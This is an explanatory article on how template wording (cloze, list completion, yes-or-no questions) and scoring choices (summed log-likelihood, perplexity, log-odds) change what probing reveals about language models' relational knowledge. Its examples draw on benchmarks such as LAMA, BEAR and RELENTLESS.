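# Probing language models for relational knowledge: how question-answer and fill-in-the-blank templates change the results

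## What does it mean to probe a language model for a relation?

Probing a language model means testing what information it holds by giving it chosen text and recording the probabilities or answers it produces. Relational knowledge is information about how two things connect, such as that Paris is the capital of France, Dell competes with HP, or Socrates influenced Plato. A language model stores only numerical weights, not entries that can be looked up as in a database. A researcher who wants to know whether those weights encode the rivalry between Dell and HP therefore has to phrase it as a statement or question and treat the model's response as evidence.

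The wording of a probe affects the evidence it provides. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) popularized this kind of probing with their LAMA test. They wrote one statement by hand for each relation and found that, for some relations, a different wording made the same model's results better or worse.

### Three kinds of language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. After "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "of" very little. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but one 12-word German sentence in the textbook splits into 27 tokens. Names often split into several tokens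 too, which is a problem for a test that allows only one, because no single token spells "Manchester United".

Which prompts suit a model depends on which words it can use to predict a token. BERT, a masked model, is trained by hiding 15% of the tokens in a text and predicting them from the words on both sides, an exercise that Jurafsky and Martin link to the fill-in-the-blank or "cloze" task of the 1950s. A masked model can therefore fill a blank anywhere in a statement, as in "Dante was born in ____ in the year 1265". It does not write running text, so it is poorly suited to open questions.

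GPT, OPT, Llama and Claude are left-to-right models, also called causal or decoder-only models, which predict each token from the earlier ones alone. With such a model, the researcher can put the blank at the end of the statement, or fill it with each candidate answer and compare the probabilities of the complete sentences. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) use the second method in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*. They score "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" against "Balach Marri died in Iran" and similar sentences, and count the most probable one as the model's answer. The method also works for masked models with a small change in the calculation, so they can test both kinds of model the same way.

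T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the input in both directions, and its decoder produces the output from left to right. A question with a separate answer fits this design because the question can go into the encoder and the answer can come from the decoder. Left-to-right models have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general purposes, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), although developers still build new encoder-decoders, such as *T5Gemma 2* (2025).

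### Facts and graded relations

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Dante, born-in, Florence). *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a set of entities, a set of relation types, and a set of triples (s, r, o) in which s and o are entities and r is a relation type. Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, is a common source of these triples. To test a model on a triple, the researcher writes the relation as a sentence, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", inserts Dante, hides Florence and looks at what the model predicts in its place. Petroni and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the hidden object in a statement that expresses the fact, but their definition does not specify which statement to use.

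The relation "capital of" suits the format well. France has one capital, which any reference work lists, so a prediction is either right or wrong. Accuracy, the share of test items the model gets right, is therefore a sensible summary.

"Rival of" is harder to judge. Dell and HP are rivals, and so are Liverpool FC and Manchester United, but it is less clear whether the UK and France are, or *Doctor Who* and *Game of Thrones*. *A RELENTLESS Benchmark for Modelling Graded Relations between Named Entities* (Ushio, Camacho Collados and Schockaert, 2023) calls such relations graded. People can rank pairs by how well they satisfy the relation, but they struggle to say where the rivals stop and the non-rivals begin. Influence is also graded. One could argue that the Beatles influenced most contemporary pop music, but they clearly influenced some bands more directly than others.

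Conventional knowledge bases mostly omit graded relations, which is one reason to ask whether language models could supply them. The task is also demanding, because a ranking for "known for" has to place Microsoft and Windows, the Beatles and "Hey Jude", and France and wine on one scale. Ushio and colleagues point out that hardly any text makes such comparisons. A model is therefore very unlikely to have copied the ranking from its training data.

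A graded relation has no natural cutoff between pairs that have it and pairs that don't, so a researcher who wants to measure accuracy would have to choose one. That choice can determine the result, as the numbers further down show. It makes more sense to have people rank the pairs, derive a second ranking from the model's output, and measure how closely the two agree.

### One relation in three wordings

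A template is a fixed wording with slots into which the researcher inserts entities; the filled-in text is the prompt. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a declarative sentence that becomes natural and true once the right object is in its slot. Lists and questions can have slots as well, and the broader sense covers all of them. Here is "rival of" in three templates, with Netflix and Disney Plus as the pair under test:

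| Template | Prompt | What the researcher reads off |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Netflix is a rival of ____. | The probability of "Disney Plus" in the blank |
| List completion | Complete this list of rivals: Dell and HP; Sprite and 7 Up; ____ | The probability of "Netflix and Disney Plus" as the next item |
| Question-answer | Are Netflix and Disney Plus rivals? Answer yes or no. | The probability of "yes", or the written answer |

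All three prompts concern the same relation, but the researcher measures the probability of one name in the first, of two names in the second and of the word "yes" in the third. (Many studies convert these probabilities into perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to the model.) The three numbers may not rise and fall together. In the cloze prompt, for instance, the probabilities of all possible ways to fill the blank add up to one. If Netflix has many strong rivals, each may get only a small share, even though "yes" would be a very probable answer to the question about any of them. This problem hardly arises with "capital of", because there is only one right answer.

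The list prompt also differs from the other two because it contains examples. A prompt without worked examples is zero-shot, and a prompt with a few of them is few-shot. Any of the templates can be used either way. The researcher can begin the question prompt with the information that Dell and HP are rivals, or cut the list prompt down to its first line. But comparing a few-shot list with a zero-shot question changes both the template and the use of examples, so the researcher cannot tell which affected the score. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that examples help mainly by demonstrating the task and the output format, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results. For a word as loose as "rival", they presumably also narrow down the meaning by indicating that companies and soft drinks count as well as football clubs.

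How a model responds to a question also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text. When researchers told an early GPT model to translate "The small dog" into French, it output "The small dog crossed the road", which is a plausible continuation but not a translation. Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, and it makes a model much more likely to carry out a request. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML are instruction-tuned versions of T5 and OPT. Base models can still answer questions to some extent, because their training text includes plenty of questions followed by answers, such as lists of frequently asked questions. But when a base model does poorly on a question template, the relation may be missing from the model, or the question format may have failed to bring it out.

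### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when knowing one tells you nothing about whether an item stands high or low in the other. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Because of the squaring, one pair that lands four places off costs as much as sixteen pairs that each land one place off.

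Suppose people rank five entity pairs from the clearest rivals (1) to the least clear (5), and two templates are each used to get a ranking of the same pairs from the same model. The numbers are invented.

| Entity pair | People | Question template | List template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With five pairs, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. The question template swaps C and D, so the squared differences from the people's ranking are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The list template swaps A with B and D with E, so its squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Both results look good, with the question template scoring slightly higher.

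Between the two templates, the squared differences in rank are 1, 1, 1, 4 and 1, which sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Each template's ranking is closer to people's ranking than to the other template's, because the two templates make different errors. Pair D lowers the correlation most, since one template ranks it a place too high and the other a place too low, leaving them two places apart.

The same table shows the trouble with accuracy, which depends on where we draw the line between rivals and non-rivals. If only the top three pairs count as rivals, the list template sorts all five pairs correctly, while the question template gets C and D wrong and scores three out of five. If the top four count, the question template sorts all five correctly and the list template only three, even though the model's output and the people's judgements are the same.

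The short formula assumes that no two items share a rank. When items tie, each takes the average of the positions the tied group occupies, and ρ is the Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) between the two sets of ranks. Averaging the two templates' ranks for each pair gives 1.5 for both A and B, 3.5 for C, 4 for D and 4.5 for E. A and B tie for the first two positions, so each has rank 1.5, and C, D and E have ranks 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between this combined ranking and the people's ranking is about 0.97, higher than for either template alone, because the templates' errors partly cancel. If both templates had misplaced the same pairs in the same direction, averaging would have preserved the error.

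### When templates disagree

Petroni and colleagues addressed the problem of wording by treating a score from one template as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, since a better template might elicit more. This is reasonable for facts, up to a point. Their models had to pick the right word from about 21,000 candidates, so a correct prediction is unlikely to be chance, and a wrong one may be due to the wording. But Safavi and Koutra describe later work in which BERT reached correct answers through shallow cues in the words of the prompt, and correct answers of that kind don't establish a lower bound. The argument is weaker still for rankings, because a researcher who tries several templates and keeps the one that best matches the people's ranking has used the people's answers to choose the test.

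Another response is to trust one format over the others. Kissling and colleagues prefer fill-in-the-blank statements because, they argue, question-answering tests introduce confounding factors such as fluency and style. Their own results suggest that these statements do not remove the problem. Rewording a statement could change the model's preferred answer, and the confidence scores that took five wordings into account best matched actual accuracy.

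Two prompts may also draw on different information in the same model. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compares the numerical values that models give for individual entities with their choices when asked which of two entities has the higher value. The choices often did not match the numbers. The study looks at cues such as an entity's popularity and which entity the prompt mentions first. If such mismatches can occur with quantities that have a correct value, they can surely occur with rivalry, where the only standard is people's judgment.

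The 0.9 and the 0.8 in the example could be two imperfect measurements of the same knowledge, in which case averaging them is sensible. They could also reflect two different things that both happen to resemble human judgement. When two templates disagree, the scores alone are not enough to determine which of these the researchers have measured.

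## How are fill-in-the-blank and question-answer templates built?

Many of today's fill-in-the-blank templates are based on LAMA. Petroni and colleagues took its facts from four existing collections. Wikidata supplied most of them, with 41 relations and up to 1,000 facts for each. Google-RE, a set of facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand, added places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, contributed statements such as "Birds have feathers". The remaining 305 items came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles.

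"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" used one handwritten template for each Wikidata and Google-RE relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", where S is the subject and O is the object. For ConceptNet, it used existing sentences that contained both terms, instead of new templates, and hid the object. It never hid the relation, because most relations can be worded in many ways and it would have been unclear which wording to count as correct.

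Every hidden answer also had to be a single token. Longer answers require researchers to choose more settings, such as how many candidate phrases to keep and how to correct for their length. Petroni and colleagues feared that these settings would obscure the knowledge they were trying to measure.

### From a question to a blank

The SQuAD items began as questions, so Petroni and colleagues had to rewrite them as statements with a blank. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ____." "____ developed the theory of relativity" would have been a smaller change, but some of the models they tested process text only from left to right and would have had no context before the blank.

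The rewriting also removes information. "Who" indicates that the answer is a person or group of people. After "developed by", the next word could also be "physicists", or even "1915", since "by" can introduce a date. "Albert" would make sense too, but it counts as wrong if the expected token is "Einstein". BERT-large, the best language model in the study, got 17.4% of these items right, against 37.5% for DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues did not test BERT on the original questions, so the study doesn't show how much the rewriting lowered its score.

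Researchers now have language models do this kind of rewriting. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can forget selected facts, includes detailed instructions for it. The blank must replace the answer itself, and the answer must be short and unique. The instructions also forbid vague phrases such as "associated with" and "known for", because too many completions would be valid. These rules work well for facts, but they exclude graded relations almost by definition. "Known for" is one of the five relations in the benchmark by Ushio and colleagues.

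### Searching for better wordings

People who write templates by hand have to guess which wording will work. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020) looked for wordings that people already use. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both members of a known pair and kept the words in between, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yielded "x was born in y". This misses the word "capital" in "The capital of France is Paris" because it comes before both names, so they also used grammatical analysis to find the phrase that connects the two. Their other method was to translate an existing template into German and back, which can turn "x shares a border with y" into "x adjoins y".

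They tested the candidates on a separate set of Wikidata facts and kept the most accurate one for each relation. This raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA's Wikidata facts from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several templates raised it to 39.6%. Accuracy rose much more for some relations. For example, replacing "x is a subclass of y" with "x is a type of y" raised it by 22.7 points, perhaps because "subclass" is rare outside technical writing.

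For religion, the template "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion". The two differ in meaning, because someone who grew up Catholic is affiliated with a religion without having converted to it. A template can evidently elicit the right answers while describing a different relation, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it means what the researcher intended.

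*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) builds templates without natural wording. Its program puts five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank. At each step, it estimates which replacements for one of these tokens would most increase the probability of the correct answers to a batch of known facts, tests the most promising ones, and keeps the best. For the position an athlete plays, it produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which isn't a sentence but contains words from several sports.

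Accuracy on the same facts rose to 43.3%, though the gains were uneven. BERT got 0.75% of musical genres right with "[X] plays [Y] music" and 55.42% with the optimised tokens. But for "[X] is the capital of [Y]", optimisation reduced accuracy from 73.93% to 40.17%. Optimisation seems to help most where the handwritten template is poor, and there is little to improve in a phrase as clear as "is the capital of".

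A model first converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, adjusted those numbers directly, so their prompts need not correspond to words. Their method, OptiPrompt, reached 48.6%, although they showed that optimised prompts also pick up patterns in the training facts. The handwritten templates were still the best for capitals.

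These methods are hard to apply to rivalry or influence. Zhong and colleagues tuned their prompts on 800 facts per relation, but Ushio and colleagues provide only five example pairs and 20 validation pairs. Readers also couldn't tell whether a string of trigger tokens means "rival" or merely "similar". *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, recommends that future methods produce prompts people can interpret. This seems essential for graded relations, where people can't use an answer key to settle what the prompt means.

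### Longer answers and whole statements

The one-token rule excludes many answers. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) calculated in *BEAR* that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, splits 88% of the names of 194 UN member states into several tokens. A test that follows the rule therefore has to skip most countries, which makes it a poor test of geography.

*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) drops the limit on answer length and covers 234 Wikidata relations. It also replaces the blank with one short question per relation, such as "What languages does Natalie Portman speak?" The prompt begins with up to ten answered questions about other people, with semicolons between the languages and a percent sign at the end of each answer. This format lets a program split the model's reply into separate answers and check each one. Kalo and Fichtel accept every name that Wikidata lists for an entity, so both "USA" and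 "United States of America" count as correct.

With ten examples in the prompt, OPT-13B scored 52.9% on LAMA's facts but only 24.0% on the same 40 relations in KAMEL. (The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model gives.) Both tests used the same question format, so the format can't explain the gap. KAMEL's answers are longer, and many of its entities are obscure. Models also did badly on questions with several correct answers. Kalo and Fichtel attribute this partly to the random choice of examples. Most of the examples had a single answer, so the prompt gave little sign that a list was wanted.

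Wiland and colleagues went back to statements but removed the blank. They compare the probabilities of complete statements, one per candidate answer, a method that Kissling and colleagues later used. The answer can therefore have any number of tokens and appear anywhere in the sentence. Within each relation, every candidate is the correct answer equally often, whereas in LAMA "Antarctica" was the answer to 72% of the questions about continents.

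BEAR has 7,731 items for 60 relations, with three templates per relation to reduce the influence of any one wording. When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of … is …" with a template containing "has its governmental seat in", the accuracy of one BERT model on capitals fell by about 80%. Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain this drop. The Llama 2 models showed no drop, so the same change in wording can affect models very differently.

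*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses BEAR to measure how efficiently models learn facts, and *Under the Influence* (2026) uses it to evaluate methods that trace a model's output back to its training text. Kissling and colleagues added two templates per relation. The templates often differ only slightly, as in "X was born in Y", "X's place of birth is Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y".

### Changing one part of a sentence at a time

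Even these three sentences differ in word order, vocabulary and grammar all at once, so if one works better than another, it is hard to say why. Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, built a test called ConPare-LAMA to separate these effects. The subject, relation and object always stay in the same main clause. The researchers then add the type of the subject, the object, or both, using either an extra clause or an apposition, meaning a noun placed directly beside the name. With the plain sentence, that makes seven versions for each of 60 relations. Filling them with the types listed in Wikidata and ConceptNet produces about 34 million prompts.

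The table gives BERT's accuracy on the Wikidata facts. The prompts illustrate the sentence forms.

| Added information | Form | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | Paris is the capital of ____. | 27.9% |
| Type of subject | Clause | Paris is a city and is the capital of ____. | 33.6% |
| Type of subject | Apposition | The city Paris is the capital of ____. | 32.1% |
| Type of object | Clause | Paris is the capital of ____, which is a country. | 36.5% |
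| Type of object | Apposition | Paris is the capital of the country ____. | 26.3% |

Stating the answer's type helped most when it was in a separate clause, and stating it in an apposition slightly hurt BERT's performance. Linzbach and colleagues suggest that the apposition moves the blank farther from the words that express the relation. Clauses also interfered less with what the models already knew. Of the 6,105 facts RoBERTa got right with the plain sentence, it got 80% right in all three versions with clauses, but only 54% in all three with appositions.

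The gains over the plain sentence are probably overstated. Each relation has several possible types, and for these results the researchers chose the type that gave the correct answer the highest probability, which requires already knowing the answer. The comparison between clauses and appositions is fairer, since both had the same advantage. A left-to-right model also cannot use "which is a country" to fill the blank, because those words come after the blank.

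### What a question adds

Questions come in three main forms, and each gives the model information that the blank in "The theory of relativity was developed by ____" does not.

| Form | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Who developed the theory of relativity? | A request for an answer, and often the type of answer |
| Yes-or-no question | Did Einstein develop the theory of relativity? | The candidate answer and a choice of two replies |
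| Multiple choice | Who developed the theory of relativity? A. Newton, B. Einstein, C. Bohr | The candidate answer and its competitors |

The first words of an open question affect how much it reveals about the answer. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) lists three published questions for the developer of a piece of software: "By whom was x developed?", "Which company developed x?" and "What is the name of x's developer?" The second rules out individuals and is misleading for Apache Derby, a program in the study that comes from a non-profit foundation.

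A yes-or-no question tests recognition instead of recall. A model may give "yes" a high probability when the question names Einstein, even if it would not produce the name itself. The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on the wrong options. A question whose answer is Einstein is trivial if the alternatives are Beethoven and Napoleon, but harder if they are Newton and Bohr. BEAR is multiple choice in a looser sense, because the model processes each statement separately, without the competing answers in its input.

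### Templates for rivals, allies and influences

To rank entity pairs by rivalry, alliance and influence, using both statements and questions, a researcher first writes a description of each relation. Ushio and colleagues use "competitors or rivals" and "friends or allies". The double terms are useful because Sprite and 7 Up are more naturally competitors than rivals, and most people would not call Elsa and Anna, the sisters in *Frozen*, allies. "Enemies" would be a poor substitute for "rivals" because it would favour Israel and Palestine over Dell and HP. "The main rival of" would also be a poor choice. Only one company can be Netflix's main rival, so the template would test whether a company ranks first rather than how strong the rivalry is.

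The description also has to make the relation's direction clear. Rivalry and alliance normally hold both ways, which "Dell and HP are rivals" expresses better than "Dell is a rival of HP". One name still has to come first, so a careful researcher scores both orders and averages the scores. "Socrates influenced Plato" and "Plato influenced Socrates", however, are separate claims. The question "Are Socrates and Plato connected by influence?" doesn't distinguish them, because the answer is yes whichever way the influence ran.

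Ushio and colleagues describe influence as "what has influenced different entities", which doesn't say which member of a pair comes first. Only their examples, which list Plato before Socrates and Messi before Maradona, show that the influenced person comes first. "James Brown : Michael Jackson" therefore means that Jackson influenced Brown. People put this pair in the bottom 30% of the ranking, but two models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, put it in the top 30%. Perhaps the prompt didn't convey the direction, or perhaps the models responded to the close connection between the two singers regardless of direction.

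One check is to swap the names. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) does this for parts and wholes. A sentence like "A wheel is part of a car" should be more probable than "A car is part of a wheel", but in almost a quarter of cases the sensible sentence was no more probable than its swapped version. The check is less decisive for influence, which can be mutual. For example, Ushio and colleagues' annotators ranked Coca-Cola and Pepsi in the top 30% for influence in both orders.

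Examples narrow the meaning of a relation, sometimes too much. If every example of rivals is a pair of companies, the UK and France no longer fit. Ushio and colleagues therefore chose examples that were both highly ranked and varied. For influence, every example has to list the two parties in the same order. If the other examples put the influenced party first, a single reversed pair, such as Socrates before Plato, suggests that either order is acceptable.

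The examples also need an order, and the rivalry relation doesn't determine one. The last example comes right before the pair being tested. The researcher should at least use the same order for every test pair. Otherwise, a difference in results between Netflix and Disney Plus and the UK and France might come from the order of the examples.

Mixed entity types are also a problem. Wiland and colleagues dropped relations that covered too many kinds of entity, such as "country", which in Wikidata connects ships, events and websites to countries. Someone studying alliances cannot drop the relation, even though its pairs include a protest movement and a person (Extinction Rebellion and Greta Thunberg). A question that begins "Which country is an ally of …" would exclude that pair.

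Adding types to the names, as Linzbach and colleagues did, could help when names are ambiguous. In the ranking for "similar to", all four models that Ushio and colleagues examined closely ranked "Shark : Bush" far too low, presumably because nothing in the input identified the names as appliance brands. But types can also mislead. Three of those models ranked Serena Williams and Andy Murray much too high as rivals, probably because both play tennis. Adding types, as in "the tennis player Serena Williams and the tennis player Andy Murray", would strengthen that cue.

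If the template has a blank, its position determines which entities compete for the probability. Socrates competes with everyone else who influenced Plato in "Plato was influenced by ____", while Plato competes with everyone else whom Socrates influenced in "Socrates influenced ____". A pair made up of a major thinker and a minor follower could therefore score well with the first template and badly with the second, so a ranking that mixes the two would be meaningless. Scoring the whole statement avoids choosing a blank and allows more natural word order. To keep word order natural, the Persian templates in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* can also have the object anywhere in the sentence. A native speaker wrote them from scratch because machine-translated templates often contain errors.

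Finally, the sentence has to be grammatical with every pair in it. LAMA's template for citizenship, "[X] is [Y] citizen", is not, because Wikidata's answer is a country, such as Italy, where the grammatical wording would be "an Italian". The description of influence that Ushio and colleagues use works well enough as a list heading, but their yes-or-no question turns it into something like "Are Plato and Socrates what has influenced different entities?" Such errors matter most when they affect some pairs and not others. "Is a rival of" is grammatical with Netflix but not with the Beatles, which takes "are", so a low score for the band may reflect bad grammar rather than weak rivalry. Wiland and colleagues looked for these problems by filling each template with five random pairs and having GPT-4 check the results.

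With the names joined by "and", the verb is always plural, and "influenced" is the same for one person or a whole band. Articles, as in "the CIA", can be stored with the name. This leads to templates like these:

| Relation | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Rival of | Dell and HP are competitors or rivals. | Are Dell and HP competitors or rivals? Answer yes or no. |
| Ally of | The CIA and MI6 are friends or allies. | Are the CIA and MI6 friends or allies? Answer yes or no. |
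| Influenced by | Socrates influenced Plato. | Did Socrates influence Plato? Answer yes or no. |

The statement and the question in each row now share almost all their words, so a difference in results is easier to attribute to the format. However, the model answers each question with only yes or no, so its written answers can't be used to rank the pairs. To find out whether Dell and HP are clearer rivals than the UK and France, the researcher has to compare the probability of "yes" for each pair.

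## How does a model's output become a score and a ranking?

For a prompt about Dell and HP, a model produces a probability for every token in the text, including the names and the answer "yes". Researchers combine some of these probabilities into one score per pair, then sort the pairs by score to get the ranking. They must choose which tokens to count (the scored span) and whether to add or average their log-probabilities. Either choice can reverse a ranking, even with the same model and wording.

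### The formulas

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. These products become tiny, so researchers take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative of a token's log-probability is its surprisal, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6.

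LAMA uses the probability of the masked token. For a pair (a, b), the score is

log P(b | the template with a inserted and b hidden).

This score exists only if b is a single token. For a longer name, the researcher can sum the log-likelihoods of its tokens b₁ to bₙ after the context x:

ℓ(b | x) = log P(b₁ | x) + log P(b₂ | x, b₁) + … + log P(bₙ | x, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁).

Wiland and colleagues instead sum the log-probabilities over the whole statement. In their illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, against −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The words "The capital of Uganda is" add the same amount to all four sums, so they don't affect the order. When both names vary, the opening words can affect it. The log-likelihood of "Dell is a rival of HP" includes the log-probability of starting a sentence with "Dell", which has nothing to do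 with HP, so pairs with a common first name have an advantage. To rank pairs, it is safer to count only what comes after the first name.

A masked model does not predict text from left to right, so researchers hide one token at a time, predict it from all the others and add up the log-probabilities. The total is called a pseudo-log-likelihood. This method inflates the score of a word with several tokens, because the visible pieces make the hidden one easier to predict. Wiland and colleagues therefore also hide the later pieces of the same word. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test for stereotypes about communities in Goa, makes the same correction because its models are likely to split names such as "Tarvotti" and "Mundkar". The correction does not hide later words, so "Aires" is still visible when the model predicts "Buenos".

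Perplexity averages instead of summing. For a span of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model, so the pair with the lowest perplexity ranks first.

With a question q, the simplest score is log P(Yes | q). The perplexity of that one token is 1/P(Yes | q), so it gives the same ranking. The log-odds also take "No" into account:

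log-odds = log P(Yes | q) − log P(No | q).

The two scores can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.50 for *Doctor Who* and *Game of Thrones*, while the figures for Netflix and Disney Plus are 0.30 and 0.10. The probability of "Yes" ranks the television series first, but the log-odds rank the streaming services first, at 1.10 against −0.11 for the series. The other 0.60 of the services' probability went to replies that start differently, perhaps "They are direct competitors", and it seems wrong to count those against the pair. But log-odds can mislead if "Yes" and "No" are both very improbable, because they compare two replies that the model would hardly ever give.

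| Score | What it measures | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Masked token | Log-probability of a one-token name in the blank | Token probabilities from a masked model |
| Summed log-likelihood | Total log-probability of a name or statement | Probability of every token in the span |
| Perplexity | Exponential of the average surprisal in the span | Probability of every token in the span |
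| "Yes" | Log-probability of "Yes" as the reply | Probability of "Yes" |
| Log-odds | Log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" |
| Sorted list | Position of the pair in a written reply | Only the reply |

A service that returns only the most probable next tokens may be enough to compute the two question scores, but it is not enough to compute the perplexity of a given text, because the text may contain tokens too improbable to be returned.

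### Rankings from written replies

Ushio and colleagues could not get token log-likelihoods from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they asked these models to sort the pairs. They gave the models the description of the relation, the five example pairs and the full list of test pairs, and asked for the list in descending order without omissions or duplicates. The models often left pairs out, especially those less similar to the examples. Ushio and colleagues put the missing pairs at the bottom, which is a reasonable guess about where they belong as a group but gives no information about their order.

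A researcher can also ask for one comparison at a time. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024), in *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether bananas taste sweeter than chicken, with the instruction to answer only yes or no. When a model replied in some other way, they substituted a random answer. One of their methods for turning comparisons into a ranking gives each item the score

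(comparisons won − comparisons lost) / comparisons made,

so an item that wins seven out of ten gets 0.4. Their other method looks for one weight per item such that winners have higher weights than losers, by as wide a margin as possible.

For rivalry, the question would be something like "Are Dell and HP clearer rivals than the UK and France?" This asks for a graded judgement directly, but comparing all 84 pairs in Ushio and colleagues' rivalry test set with each other takes 3,486 questions. Kumar and colleagues therefore chose methods that can work with a sample of the comparisons. When they trained models for ranking, scoring each entity separately also worked very well, although a model that made comparisons got the best results overall.

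### How the scored span changes the ranking

Suppose a list prompt begins with 60 tokens of instructions and examples, whose total surprisal is 120 nats. Pair A adds 4 tokens and 12 nats. Pair B has longer names and adds 8 tokens and 16 nats.

| Score | Pair A | Pair B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood of the pair | −12 | −16 | A |
| Perplexity of the pair | exp(12/4) ≈ 20.1 | exp(16/8) ≈ 7.4 | B |
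| Summed log-likelihood of the whole text | −132 | −136 | A |
| Perplexity of the whole text | exp(132/64) ≈ 7.9 | exp(136/68) ≈ 7.4 | B |

The sum favours A because B has more tokens to pay for. The average favours B because each of its tokens is cheaper.

The shared beginning affects the comparison of perplexities but cancels out of the comparison of sums. Pair B has four more tokens than A and adds four nats of surprisal, or one nat per extra token. The text with pair A averages about two nats per token, so the extra tokens bring the average down. Suppose the same 60 tokens had a total surprisal of only 40 nats. The perplexity of the whole text would then be about 2.25 with A and 2.28 with B, and A would come first. Rewording the instructions can therefore reverse the ranking even if the names' probabilities don't change.

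Whole-text perplexity causes a different problem with questions. Suppose the shared wording again has 60 tokens and 120 nats, and the names take up five tokens in both of these invented cases:

| | Macallan and Suntory | The United Kingdom and France |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the names | 25 nats | 13 nats |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Surprisal of "Yes" | 0.22 nats | 0.92 nats |
| Total surprisal (66 tokens) | 145.22 nats | 133.92 nats |
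| Perplexity of the whole text | 9.0 | 7.6 |

The probability of "Yes" ranks the two whisky makers higher, but the perplexity of the whole text ranks the two countries higher. The countries' names are 12 nats more predictable, while the answer favours the whisky makers by only 0.7 nats. To offset the 12 nats, "Yes" would have to be about 160,000 times as probable for the whisky makers as for the countries. Whole-text perplexity therefore mainly measures how predictable the names are, even though the prompt is a question about rivalry. This also affects Ushio and colleagues' comparison, because they scored the whole text for some models and only the final answer for others.

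The problem is older than today's large models. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested whether models could tell what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." They replaced "it" with each candidate and compared the probabilities. The full score, which covers the whole sentence, could favour "the suitcase" simply because "trophy" was a rare word in the training text. Their partial score counts only the words after the candidate:

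P("is too big" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy").

On 273 such sentences, a word-level model got 53.8% right with the full score and 56.4% with the partial one. In a separate error analysis, partial scoring corrected 64 of 102 mistakes. On a smaller set of 60 questions, the full score did better, 60.0% to 53.3%, a difference of only four questions.

For rivalry, the researcher can likewise score only "competitors or rivals" in "Dell and HP are competitors or rivals", given "Dell and HP are". The scored words are the same for every pair, as "Yes" is for every question, so the length and rarity of the names don't add directly to the score.

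### Several wordings for one answer

If the researcher scores a name, other names for the same thing take some of its probability, as with "Disney Plus" and "Disney+", or "HP" and "Hewlett-Packard". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one. The ranking changed with the name used for the United States, although the model's information about populations was the same.

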